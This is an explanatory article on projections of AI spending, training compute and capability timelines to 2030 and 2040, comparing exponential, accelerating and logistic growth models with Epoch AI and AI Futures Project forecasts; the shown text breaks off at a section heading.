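# Projections of AI investment, use and threats to 2030 and 2040, and the growth they assume

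## What AI projections measure and how exponential growth works

Banks, government agencies, research institutes and expert panels project how much the world will spend on artificial intelligence (AI), how widely people and firms will use it, and how much harm it will do. The projections usually run to 2030, and some extend to 2040 or 2050. Many start from a quantity that has recently grown very fast, so they depend on an assumption, sometimes unstated, about how long the fast growth will last.

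Lee and Greenbaum (2026), in *Tracking Trillions*, estimate that capital expenditure on AI will total about $7.6 trillion between 2026 and 2031. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, which here means chips, data centres and power supply. The consultancy BCG projects that AI's share of company technology budgets will rise from 5% today to 25% in 2030, according to *Who pays for AI's $2.6 trillion build-out?* (Estrada, 2026). Threats are harder to quantify. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

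These are very different claims. Lee and Greenbaum describe their work as a way of testing assumptions, "not a forecast of future spending". BCG's 25% comes from one illustrative scenario, in which companies spend the amount the AI industry would need to cover its costs and pay its investors. Anyone projecting AI crime to 2030 has to estimate the present amount before choosing a growth rate.

### Projections, forecasts and scenarios

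A projection is a future value calculated from stated assumptions, whether or not its author thinks that value is the most likely. A forecast is what its author expects to happen, ideally with a probability or a range. A scenario is a description of a possible future and does not need a probability.

In *Robust fundamentals justify higher AI capex*, the bank UBS forecasts that global AI capex will rise from $423 billion in 2025 to $1.3 trillion in 2030. Unlike a what-if calculation, a forecast can turn out to be wrong. UBS expected $571 billion for 2026, but by August 2026 Goldman Sachs economists were putting the year's AI investment at about $1 trillion. Differences in definition may explain some of that gap, though probably not all of it.

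People easily confuse projections with predictions. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated in *Science* that the human population would approach infinity on 13 November 2026 "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millennia". When the day came, Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, treated the paper as a failed prediction. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, objected that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to hold the population down. If Rocha is right, the paper contained a projection, meant to show what would happen if past growth continued.

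Forecasters may also be predicting different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

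### Annual figures, running totals and scope

Cumulative totals can make growth look larger than it is. *More than $3.5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending at risk by 2030* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that Gartner, a research firm, expects AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. Spending that starts at $1 trillion and grows by 17% a year adds up to about $6 trillion over those four years. By comparison, the market researcher TrendForce estimates that nine large cloud companies will raise their capital spending by 106% in 2026, according to *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (EconoTimes, 2026). Gartner's total therefore seems to assume a sharp slowdown in growth.

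The consultancy PwC projects that AI infrastructure investment will total $31.6 trillion through 2050, with annual data-centre spending reaching $1.8 trillion by 2050 (Revell, 2026, *AI infrastructure investment projected to top $31T by 2050*). TrendForce expects spending by the nine companies it counts to pass $1.5 trillion in 2027. If the two counts are at all comparable, annual spending in PwC's projection has to level off almost immediately.

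What a projection counts matters as much as the years it covers. Newspapers usually quote $794 billion for 2026, which is the expected capital spending of the American hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. This figure leaves out private and foreign companies and includes some spending unrelated to AI. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) corrects for this and reaches about $1 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States. Gartner's wider count of "AI spending" for the same year is $2.7 trillion, according to IANS's *Global AI spending to surge by 49.5 pc this year* (2026).

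Growth rates that mix these series are meaningless because the firms are counting different things. For example, BCG says the industry will need $2.6 trillion a year from its customers by 2030. That would be growth of 27% a year from Goldman's $1 trillion, but a slight decline from Gartner's $2.7 trillion.

### Where the numbers come from

Trend extrapolation, the simplest method, involves fitting a curve to past observations and extending it into the future. Sarma and colleagues note that the computing power used to train the leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and such steady growth makes extrapolation tempting. The method stays close to measured data, but it works only if past trends continue, so it can't be used to predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

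Bottom-up models build a total from its parts. Lee and Greenbaum begin with Wall Street's estimates of the chip designer Nvidia's sales, treat those sales as 75% of all spending on AI computing, and add the cost of what the chips need around them. They assume that a processor costing $80,500 draws 3 kilowatts, which requires roughly $45,000 of data centre and $7,500 of new power supply before any allowance for cooling. A reader can change one assumption, such as how many years a chip lasts, and see how the total changes. However, the growth rate is an input to the model. Annual capital spending rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, about 16% a year, because it roughly follows the analysts' sales estimates. After 2031 the model assumes that computing grows by 5% a year.

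Expert surveys can cover questions for which no data series exists. Bengio and colleagues cite a panel whose median member expects AI to use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030. But answers depend heavily on wording. In one survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two events sound nearly the same. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, which pool the estimates of many participants, react faster to news. However, they need questions with a clear test of success, and the narrower targets that result tend to give earlier dates.

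Scenario exercises describe several possible outcomes rather than forecasting a single number. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, drew up four scenarios for AI in 2030, and Bengio and colleagues present all four as plausible. Each has a historical analogue with a different growth pattern. Passenger aircraft got faster from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery slowed after a highly productive period. Computing power on chips doubled about every two years for five decades, and DNA sequencing improved at an accelerating rate from 2000 to 2020.

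### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every period. The formula is

x(t) = x0·e^(rt)

where x0 is the starting value, t the time in years, e about 2.718 and r the continuous growth rate. Published figures usually quote the annual percentage g instead, and r = ln(1 + g). Growth of 25% a year means r = 0.223; growth of 40% means r = 0.336.

The annual growth rate between two values n years apart is the nth root of the later value divided by the earlier one, minus one. For the UBS forecast this gives 25% a year, the rate UBS states. That is an average. The bank's figure for 2026 implies growth of 35% in the first year and about 23% a year afterwards, so growth slows even in this bullish forecast.

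Doubling time is ln 2 divided by the continuous growth rate r, which gives 3.1 years at 25% annual growth and 2.1 years at 40%. When growth is very fast, a small change in doubling time means a large change in annual growth. The evaluation group METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) reports that its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days when it changed its set of tasks in January 2026. Over a year, the time horizon grows about tenfold at the first rate and about seventeenfold at the second.

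Suppose a quantity stands at 1 in 2026. If it grows 25% a year, it reaches about 2.4 by 2030 and 23 by 2040. At 40% a year, it reaches about 3.8 and 111. The ratio between the two paths grows 12% a year (1.40 divided by 1.25), so it is 1.6 after four years and 4.9 after fourteen. For 2030, the difference between 25% and 40% growth therefore matters less than the choice of what to count, because estimates of AI spending in 2026 alone differ by a factor of more than four. For 2040, the growth rate matters more than almost anything else.

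Analysts often plot exponential growth on a logarithmic chart, where equal vertical distances stand for equal ratios and the growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate r. The slope can be much more certain than the line's height. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, so at METR's doubling time of 89 days, even an error of that size would move the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about three and a half months.

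### Growth that speeds up

On a logarithmic chart, a line that bends upwards shows growth faster than exponential. The percentage growth rate is rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Von Foerster's population curve had this shape. Its simplified form is x(t) = C/(T − t), where C is a constant and T a fixed date. Each doubling takes half the time remaining until T, and at T the value is infinite. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the doubling times that followed from the original fit to 24 historical estimates: about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. Real population followed the curve for three decades, until the 1990s, and then fell below it. The close fit up to then gave no indication of when the curve would fail.

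No physical quantity becomes infinite, so growth of this kind can't continue in the same form forever. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions (2026)* examines the case where AI takes over AI research. In that case, progress is exponential while humans do the work, then speeds up as machines shorten each research cycle. Once the cycle can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, until capability itself reaches a limit.

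### Why early data hide the ceiling

Logistic growth, the usual S-curve, has the limit built in:

x(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t−t0)))

K is the ceiling and t0 is the midpoint, or inflection, where the quantity x reaches half of K and grows by the largest amount per year. The percentage growth rate at any moment is r(1 − x/K). While x is tiny compared with K, this rate is almost exactly r, which is why Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues say in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) that a logistic curve begins as an exponential. *The modellers' encounter with ecological theory* (2013) treats exponential growth as the logistic case in which K becomes infinitely large.

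Long before the midpoint t0, the formula reduces to x(t) ≈ K·e^(−r·t0)·e^(rt), an exponential with starting value K·e^(−r·t0). Early observations can determine r and this starting value, but not K and t0 separately. For example, doubling the ceiling K and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves the early curve unchanged.

The earlier example shows what this costs. The table adds two logistic curves that start at 1 with the same r as 40% growth.

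| Path from 1 in 2026 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% a year, no ceiling | 2.4 | 7.5 | 23 |
| 40% a year, no ceiling | 3.8 | 21 | 111 |
| 40% at first, ceiling of 50 | 3.6 | 15 | 35 |
| 40% at first, ceiling of 20 | 3.4 | 10 | 17 |

In 2030 the last three paths are within about 12% of one another, too close to tell apart with most AI statistics. By 2040 they range from 17 to 111, and the path with the low ceiling has fallen below the level that steady 25% growth would reach.

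Better measurement is of limited help in estimating where growth will level off. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-curves in which growth does not slow until the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Before that point, it would be impossible to distinguish one ceiling from another, even with infinitely many perfect observations. The ceiling of an ordinary logistic curve can in principle be recovered from such data, but *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry (2021)* finds an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling when the data stop at the middle of the curve.

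The errors are also systematic, because fitted S-curves tend to place the inflection close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that projected a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times that.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, to METR's time horizons. They dated its inflection point to 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Their curve had a smaller squared error on past data than METR's exponential (27 against 340), but they conceded that the comparison was unfair because they had tuned their curve to minimise that error. They presented a plateau as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth and said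 that data alone could not rule out either.

That curve left little room for further progress. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection, and the best models of 2025 had horizons of about 2.5 hours, so the fit implied a ceiling of around five hours at most. Such an early plateau is hard to reconcile with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which appeared nine months after Ge and colleagues published and still described the abilities of public models that bear on AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The ceiling could be higher, but the time horizons alone are not enough to locate it.

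Knowledge from outside the series does help, because some ceilings are known in advance. In BCG's figures, AI's share of company technology budgets grows fivefold in four years, or about 50% a year. At that rate it would reach 100% during 2033, so the trend cannot continue to 2040. Spending in dollars has no such fixed ceiling, although the size of the economy limits it. Nobody has identified a ceiling for the time horizon, so any argument about how long its growth can last has to rest on what drives that growth and what could run out.

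There are three competing views of those causes. The first is that recent growth rates will hold until 2030 because investment and computing power can keep expanding as they have. The second is that growth will speed up as AI systems do more of the research that improves AI. The third is that growth will slow as returns diminish or some input runs short, or that the technology will keep advancing quickly but its effects on work and the economy will take decades to spread.

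## The view that recent growth rates will hold until 2030

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI models, chips and data centres, has made the most detailed case that recent growth will last until 2030. In 2024, its *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether the growth in computing power could physically continue. A year later, *AI in 2030* extended the analysis to money, data and what the resulting systems might be able to do. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, commissioned the second report, and Google has an interest in the answer. However, Epoch states that the views are its authors' own, and it had reached a very similar estimate the year before.

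That number is an amount of training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In 2024 the largest training runs used about 5×10^25 FLOP, and the amount was growing about fourfold a year. Six more years of growth at that rate would multiply it by 4,096, to about 2×10^29 FLOP in 2030. This would be 10,000 times the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, which was itself roughly 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-2 in 2019.

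In 2024 Epoch AI projected a training run of this size but concluded only that it would probably be feasible, on a cluster of chips costing hundreds of billions of dollars. In its 2025 report, Epoch AI forecasts a rounder 10^29 FLOP on a cluster costing about $200 billion, and now calls continued growth the most likely outcome.

### What multiplies into training compute

The compute used in a training run is the number of chips, times the calculations each chip performs per second, times the length of the run. Multiplying the growth factors of these three quantities gives the growth factor of compute. Epoch AI estimated all three for leading models since 2018.

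| Factor | Growth per year | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× |
| Length of training run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× |
| Performance per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× |

The three estimates multiply to about 3.6× a year, less than the 4.17× that Epoch measures directly. They fall short because some models lack data, so each estimate draws on a different set of models. Among models with all three figures, the product grows 4.27× a year. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, more chips account for about two-fifths of the growth, longer runs for a third and better chips for the rest.

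The length of training runs is the factor most likely to stop growing before 2030. A developer that starts a very long run commits to the methods available at the start, so a rival that starts later with better chips and algorithms can overtake it. Epoch AI calculates that runs stop being worthwhile beyond about nine months. It estimates that leading runs would reach that length around May 2027 if they kept growing 1.4× a year, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Without longer runs, the measured growth rate of 4.17× a year falls to about 2.7×. In a 2025 podcast, Epoch's director Jaime Sevilla and its head of data Yafah Edelman put the remaining growth at 2.5× to 3× a year.

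In its 2024 study, Epoch AI assumed that training runs would triple in length by 2030, which spreads the work over more time and lowers the power a run needs to about 6 gigawatts. If runs stayed as long as they were in 2024, the same calculation would give about 17 gigawatts. In the 2025 report, Epoch AI accepts that run lengths may level off, and cites reports that leading runs have settled at around two months. It still forecasts growth of 4× to 5× a year, so chips have to supply the growth that longer runs would have added.

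Better chips probably can't do this alone. Theoretical limits leave room for at least a 50-fold improvement, or eleven years' worth at 1.41× a year, but Epoch expects improvement to continue at that rate rather than speed up. The rest would have to come from using more chips in each run, either because the world makes more of them or because a single run takes a larger share.

In 2025 a leading training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it ran. If that capacity grows 2.5× a year, the current growth rate of new chip capacity, and runs get no longer, training compute can keep growing 4× a year only if the share used by one run grows 1.6× a year. That share would reach about 26% in 2030, the same as the 2024 study's central estimate of what the best-supplied company could devote to a single run. If training compute grew 5× a year, the share would reach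 80%. Even at 4× a year, it would pass 100% around 2033, so the trend can barely hold until 2030 and can't continue much longer unless chip production expands faster.

### Spending and data

Money pays for the other three factors, so it isn't multiplied with them as a fourth. If compute grows 5× a year and the performance a dollar buys grows 1.49× a year, spending has to grow about 3.4× a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates from November 2026, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5× a year. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending and a quarter from cheaper computing.

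Whether developers can afford this depends on revenue. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that the leading developers' revenues had been growing 2× to 3× a year and would at that rate reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, enough to match the cost of the clusters. Spending has kept up so far. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

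Data requirements grow more slowly than compute. For the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, the 2024 study uses a standard approximation:

C = 6ND

Training compute can be estimated as C = 6ND, where N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. With the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, C = 0.3D², so the data only have to double when compute quadruples. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP would need about 8×10^14 tokens.

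Epoch AI estimates the stock of public human-written text at between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens. Training datasets have been growing 2.7× a year, which is faster than the formula requires. At that pace, developers could exhaust the text before 2030, possibly before 2027. Images, video and audio could enlarge the stock by a factor of about three according to the 2024 study, or ten or more according to the 2025 report, but nobody knows how much they would improve a model's reasoning.

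The other substitute is synthetic data. A model produces many answers to a problem, a program checks them, and developers train the next model on the correct ones. This works best for code and mathematics, where checking an answer is easy. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way, turning tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems into trillions of generated tokens. However, Epoch AI roughly estimated in 2024 that replacing natural data with synthetic data would double the compute needed to train a model.

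### How the trends look in 2026

Most of the growth rates in the 2025 report have held or risen.

| Quantity | Growth per year, 2025 report | Growth per year, 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4–5× | 5× |
| AI computing capacity | 2.3× (installed) | 2.5× (new chips sold) |
| Performance per dollar | 1.3× | 1.49× |
| Cost of training | 2.5× | 3.5× |

The figure for training compute is weaker evidence than it looks because it is an average since 2020, so a slowdown in the past year would hardly change it. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is still Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. It used about 5×10^26 FLOP, well above the 4× path at the time. By December 2026 the path has risen to about 1.2×10^27 FLOP, more than twice what Grok 4 used. Developers publish little about their training runs, so one may have exceeded Grok 4's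 compute without disclosing it.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) reported that OpenAI used less compute for the initial training of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor. OpenAI had good reasons to pause the growth of initial training, since chips were scarce and extra training on reasoning problems gave similar gains with much less compute. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that he expected no new initial training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. If he is right, the largest runs are less than a year behind the path to 2×10^29.

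Chips should no longer prevent a run of that size. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is growth of 3.3× a year, compared with 2.4× from more and better chips in the earlier breakdown. The largest site now, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At full speed it could perform 10^27 operations in about eight days, although real training runs reach only part of that speed.

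The sites now under construction suggest slower growth. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which would be growth of at most 2.2× a year from today's record. Worldwide, growth in new computing capacity has already fallen from about 6× a year in 2023 to 2.5× since 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

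### Why Epoch treats continuation as the default

According to Epoch AI, anyone who extrapolated the growth trend in 2020 would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy. Even the transformer, the design on which today's language models are built, did not change the trend. A plausible explanation is that larger models perform better and earn more, and the revenue pays for still larger ones. Growth stays exponential this way only while each larger model earns enough, or is expected to earn enough, to finance the next.

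On this view, anyone who predicts a slowdown by 2030 has to say what will cause it. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four physical constraints would allow in 2030.

| Constraint | Largest feasible run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity, with training spread across the United States | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 1×10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Training data | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
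| Latency | 3×10^30 to 1×10^32 |

Latency is the delay as data pass through a model and between chips. Training is done in batches, and each batch has to finish before the next can start, so beyond a certain point adding chips no longer makes a run faster. Training runs are still far from this limit. Epoch expects electricity to limit growth first and chip manufacturing next, and regards data as the most uncertain of the four constraints.

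Together, the constraints gave the headline figure of 2×10^29 FLOP. But the ranges are wide, and the low end for electricity is a tenth of that figure, a level the 4× trend would reach in 2028. The study therefore makes continued growth plausible but does not show that there is much margin for error.

Developers could also choose to stop scaling. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of the 2025 report, considers whether larger models might stop improving, investors might lose patience, or companies might turn to more efficient algorithms instead. Epoch AI finds no clear evidence of the first two. Algorithms have been improving throughout the period of fast growth in compute, so it sees no reason for them to replace that growth now.

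Companies might also use their chips for inference (running finished models for users) instead of training. Epoch replies that training and inference can partly substitute for each other. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute to train a model and 100 to run it. If it trains with 10 units instead, it can get the same quality from about 10 units of inference, and its total falls from 101 units to about 20. A company that wants to keep costs down should therefore expand both together.

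That reasoning assumes that a company has enough chips to choose freely. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the output of models in use, is growing about 10× a year and supply only 3× to 4×. Companies with customers waiting may be reluctant to set aside chips for a long training run, even if it would save compute later. Josh You made a similar point about OpenAI in 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP would then have occupied about half the company's chips for three months, which he told Transformer "would be pretty irresponsible".

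### From compute to capability

Epoch AI finds benchmarks (standard tests) on which models have started to improve and extends the curve, rather than trying to derive the date of human-level AI from compute. Once models score better than chance on a test, more compute usually brings fairly predictable gains. But nobody can use this method to predict when models will begin to improve at something they can't yet do at all.

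If recent growth rates hold, by 2030 AI should be able to write complex scientific software from a description in ordinary language, help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs, and answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures. Based on early trials with programmers, Epoch expects researchers to become at least 10–20% more productive at desk-based tasks. Laboratory work will change more slowly. Clinical trials take years, so few if any drugs approved by 2030 will have benefited even from the AI tools of 2025.

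AI has advanced faster in mathematics than this cautious baseline. In 2025 Epoch called it plausible that AI would prove substantial results on its own before 2030, and Sevilla and Edelman thought it might solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems, within five years. A proof made with AI came in November 2026. AI has done less well at ordinary office work. In the same month, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a trial of six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on the institute's own work tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although those two lead its index of benchmark scores. Extending a benchmark curve to 2030 is therefore a better way to predict test results than to predict which jobs AI will be able to do.

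### Why confidence falls after 2030

Sevilla and Edelman extended the same trends to 2040 in their podcast, with much less confidence. In the path they consider most likely, training runs reach 10^29 FLOP by 2030, a thousand times the 2025 level, and grow perhaps another hundredfold by 2034. This growth slows fairly mildly, from 4× a year before 2030 to about 3.2× a year afterwards. Around 2035, AI can do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person, and the economy grows by 10% a year. Robots take on much of the physical work by about 2038.

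One of the speakers said that by 2040 "my forecasting fails". They can't say how fast factories will build robots, how much faster science will advance with far more researchers, or how much an intelligence well beyond the human level would add. Their dates are also uncertain. For full automation of cognitive work, one speaker gave a 90% interval from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. The other stressed that the scenario they described was the single most likely one, and that the median date might be as much as a decade later.

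The more basic difficulty is money. The purchase price of the largest clusters has grown 1.9× a year. If the largest cluster costs $200 billion in 2030 and that rate continues, the largest in 2040 would cost more than $120 trillion, twice what all the world's workers now earn in a year. Epoch AI says that even at today's level of AI spending, markedly accelerating the production of computing power would require "dramatic economic changes".

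Growth could slow well before spending reaches such levels. Epoch AI has also published an argument that compute scaling is likely to slow down soon, which is in tension with its forecast for 2030. Investors unsure of returns will see what each step earns before deciding on the next, and larger projects take longer to build. Edelman's rule of thumb is that the first tenfold expansion takes one year, the second two, the third three, and so on. Annual growth would then fall from 10× to 3.2×, 2.2× and 1.8×. Sevilla and Edelman also expect algorithms to improve more slowly once compute growth slows, because researchers need large experiments to find better ones.

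If spending stopped growing, training compute would still grow as fast as computing gets cheaper, currently 1.49× a year. Over ten years that is a 54-fold increase, compared with a millionfold increase at 4× a year. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post from outside Epoch, projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, which would reduce today's 5× a year to a similar rate of 1.5× to 1.7×. At that rate, the hundredfold increase that Sevilla and Edelman expect between 2030 and 2034 would take until about 2040.

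## The view that AI research done by AI will speed growth up

Epoch AI's baseline assumes that human researchers will keep improving algorithms on a steady trend. If AI systems take over a growing share of that research, each generation of models will help produce the next, and the pace of progress will depend on how capable AI already is. This process, called recursive self-improvement, is the main reason to expect AI to improve faster than exponentially before 2030.

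### How the loop works

This view holds that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, will grow faster. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the growth in effective compute between two models as how many times more training compute the earlier model would have needed to match the later one using the older algorithms. If the later model used twice the compute, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

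Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. When AI speeds up researchers, they find better algorithms sooner, so software efficiency grows faster. The next model is then more capable than it would otherwise have been, and it speeds up researchers more than the last one did. This can happen even if training compute keeps growing at its old rate.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. If compute and software have contributed equally to progress, and compute keeps growing at the old rate, software efficiency has to grow three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

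Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so tripling their speed does not triple the rate of discovery. A simple formula for the growth rate of software efficiency is

g = k·L^a·E^(1−a)·S^(−b)

where L is research labour, E the compute available for experiments, S the software efficiency already reached, and k a constant. The exponent a is the weight of labour relative to experiments, and b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Cotra gives labour and experiments equal weight, so a is 1/2, and making g two to three times as large takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. This is more than hiring ten times as many people would achieve. Each researcher would have to think, read and write ten times as fast.

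### What the loop requires

The formula also shows when the loop can sustain itself. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling software efficiency doubles the research labour those chips supply. L then grows in proportion to S, and the growth rate g is proportional to S^(a−b). If a is 1/2, growth speeds up when b is below 1/2, stays exponential when b is exactly 1/2, and slows down when b is above 1/2. In July 2026 METR published a note on a new economic model of whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

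In the formula, enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments, which favours the loop. If each advance needs a certain number of large experiments however able the researchers are, compute for experiments limits the pace even when labour is unlimited. Supporters of the loop reply that better researchers get more out of the same chips. They estimate that about half of AI progress since 2020 came from better algorithms, so a tenfold speed-up in algorithmic progress would make overall progress five times as fast even with compute held constant.

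AI also has to take over more than programming, because research involves deciding which experiments are worth running, a skill known as research taste. Developers then have to train a new model before a better algorithm has its full effect. In preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, which the AI Futures Project cites, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, but the tests covered only tasks with checkable answers, where good judgement is easiest to measure.

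### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its coding and then its research, and an "intelligence explosion" follows during 2027.

The AI 2027 scenario was faster than most of the group expected. A co-author explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year, but his median had already moved to 2028. Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The co-author suggested reading the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed, which means about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly.

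In December 2025 the group replaced the story with a simulation, the AI Futures Model, which estimates when AI will reach several milestones:

- **Automated coder:** the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.
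- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The model's date for the automated coder depends on an estimate of how much effective compute it requires. The group originally chose a time horizon at which coding would count as automated and extended METR's trend until it reached that horizon. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change was based on judgement rather than measurement, and at a doubling time of four months it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

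### Coding speed-up and revenue as anchors

By August the group considered time horizons a weak basis for forecasts. Nobody knows how long a horizon a company needs before it can do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how much the trend will accelerate, and small differences in that assumption can produce very different dates.

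Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other anchors. They give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the simple version of the method assumes uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for the excess over 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

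The starting value is very uncertain. An earlier METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought these were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With a starting uplift of 1.04 and everything else unchanged, the automated coder arrives in spring 2030.

The doubling time depends heavily on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The first number is the median for 30 people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so the two are not strictly comparable. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a true fourfold speed-up across all the employees' work was very unlikely.

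The other new anchor is revenue. The leading developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The index was rising by about 15 points a year, so this corresponds to tenfold annual growth. The AI Futures Project expects revenue growth to slow, and its members' median for the current rate is five- to sevenfold a year. They then guess how much revenue a company would earn when it automates coding.

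Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three anchors, which he took as a reason to be slightly more confident. But the group chose many of the inputs by judgement and concedes that its members may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. The model also leaves out some possible bottlenecks. Lifland expects that a shortage of data would lengthen the timeline somewhat, and Halstead suggests that AI systems' unreliable judgement or poor alignment could become the limit on coding.

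| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Halstead's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The November dates are for a harder milestone, so the last revision is larger than it looks. The ranges around the August medians were also very wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070.

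### METR's assessment of Anthropic

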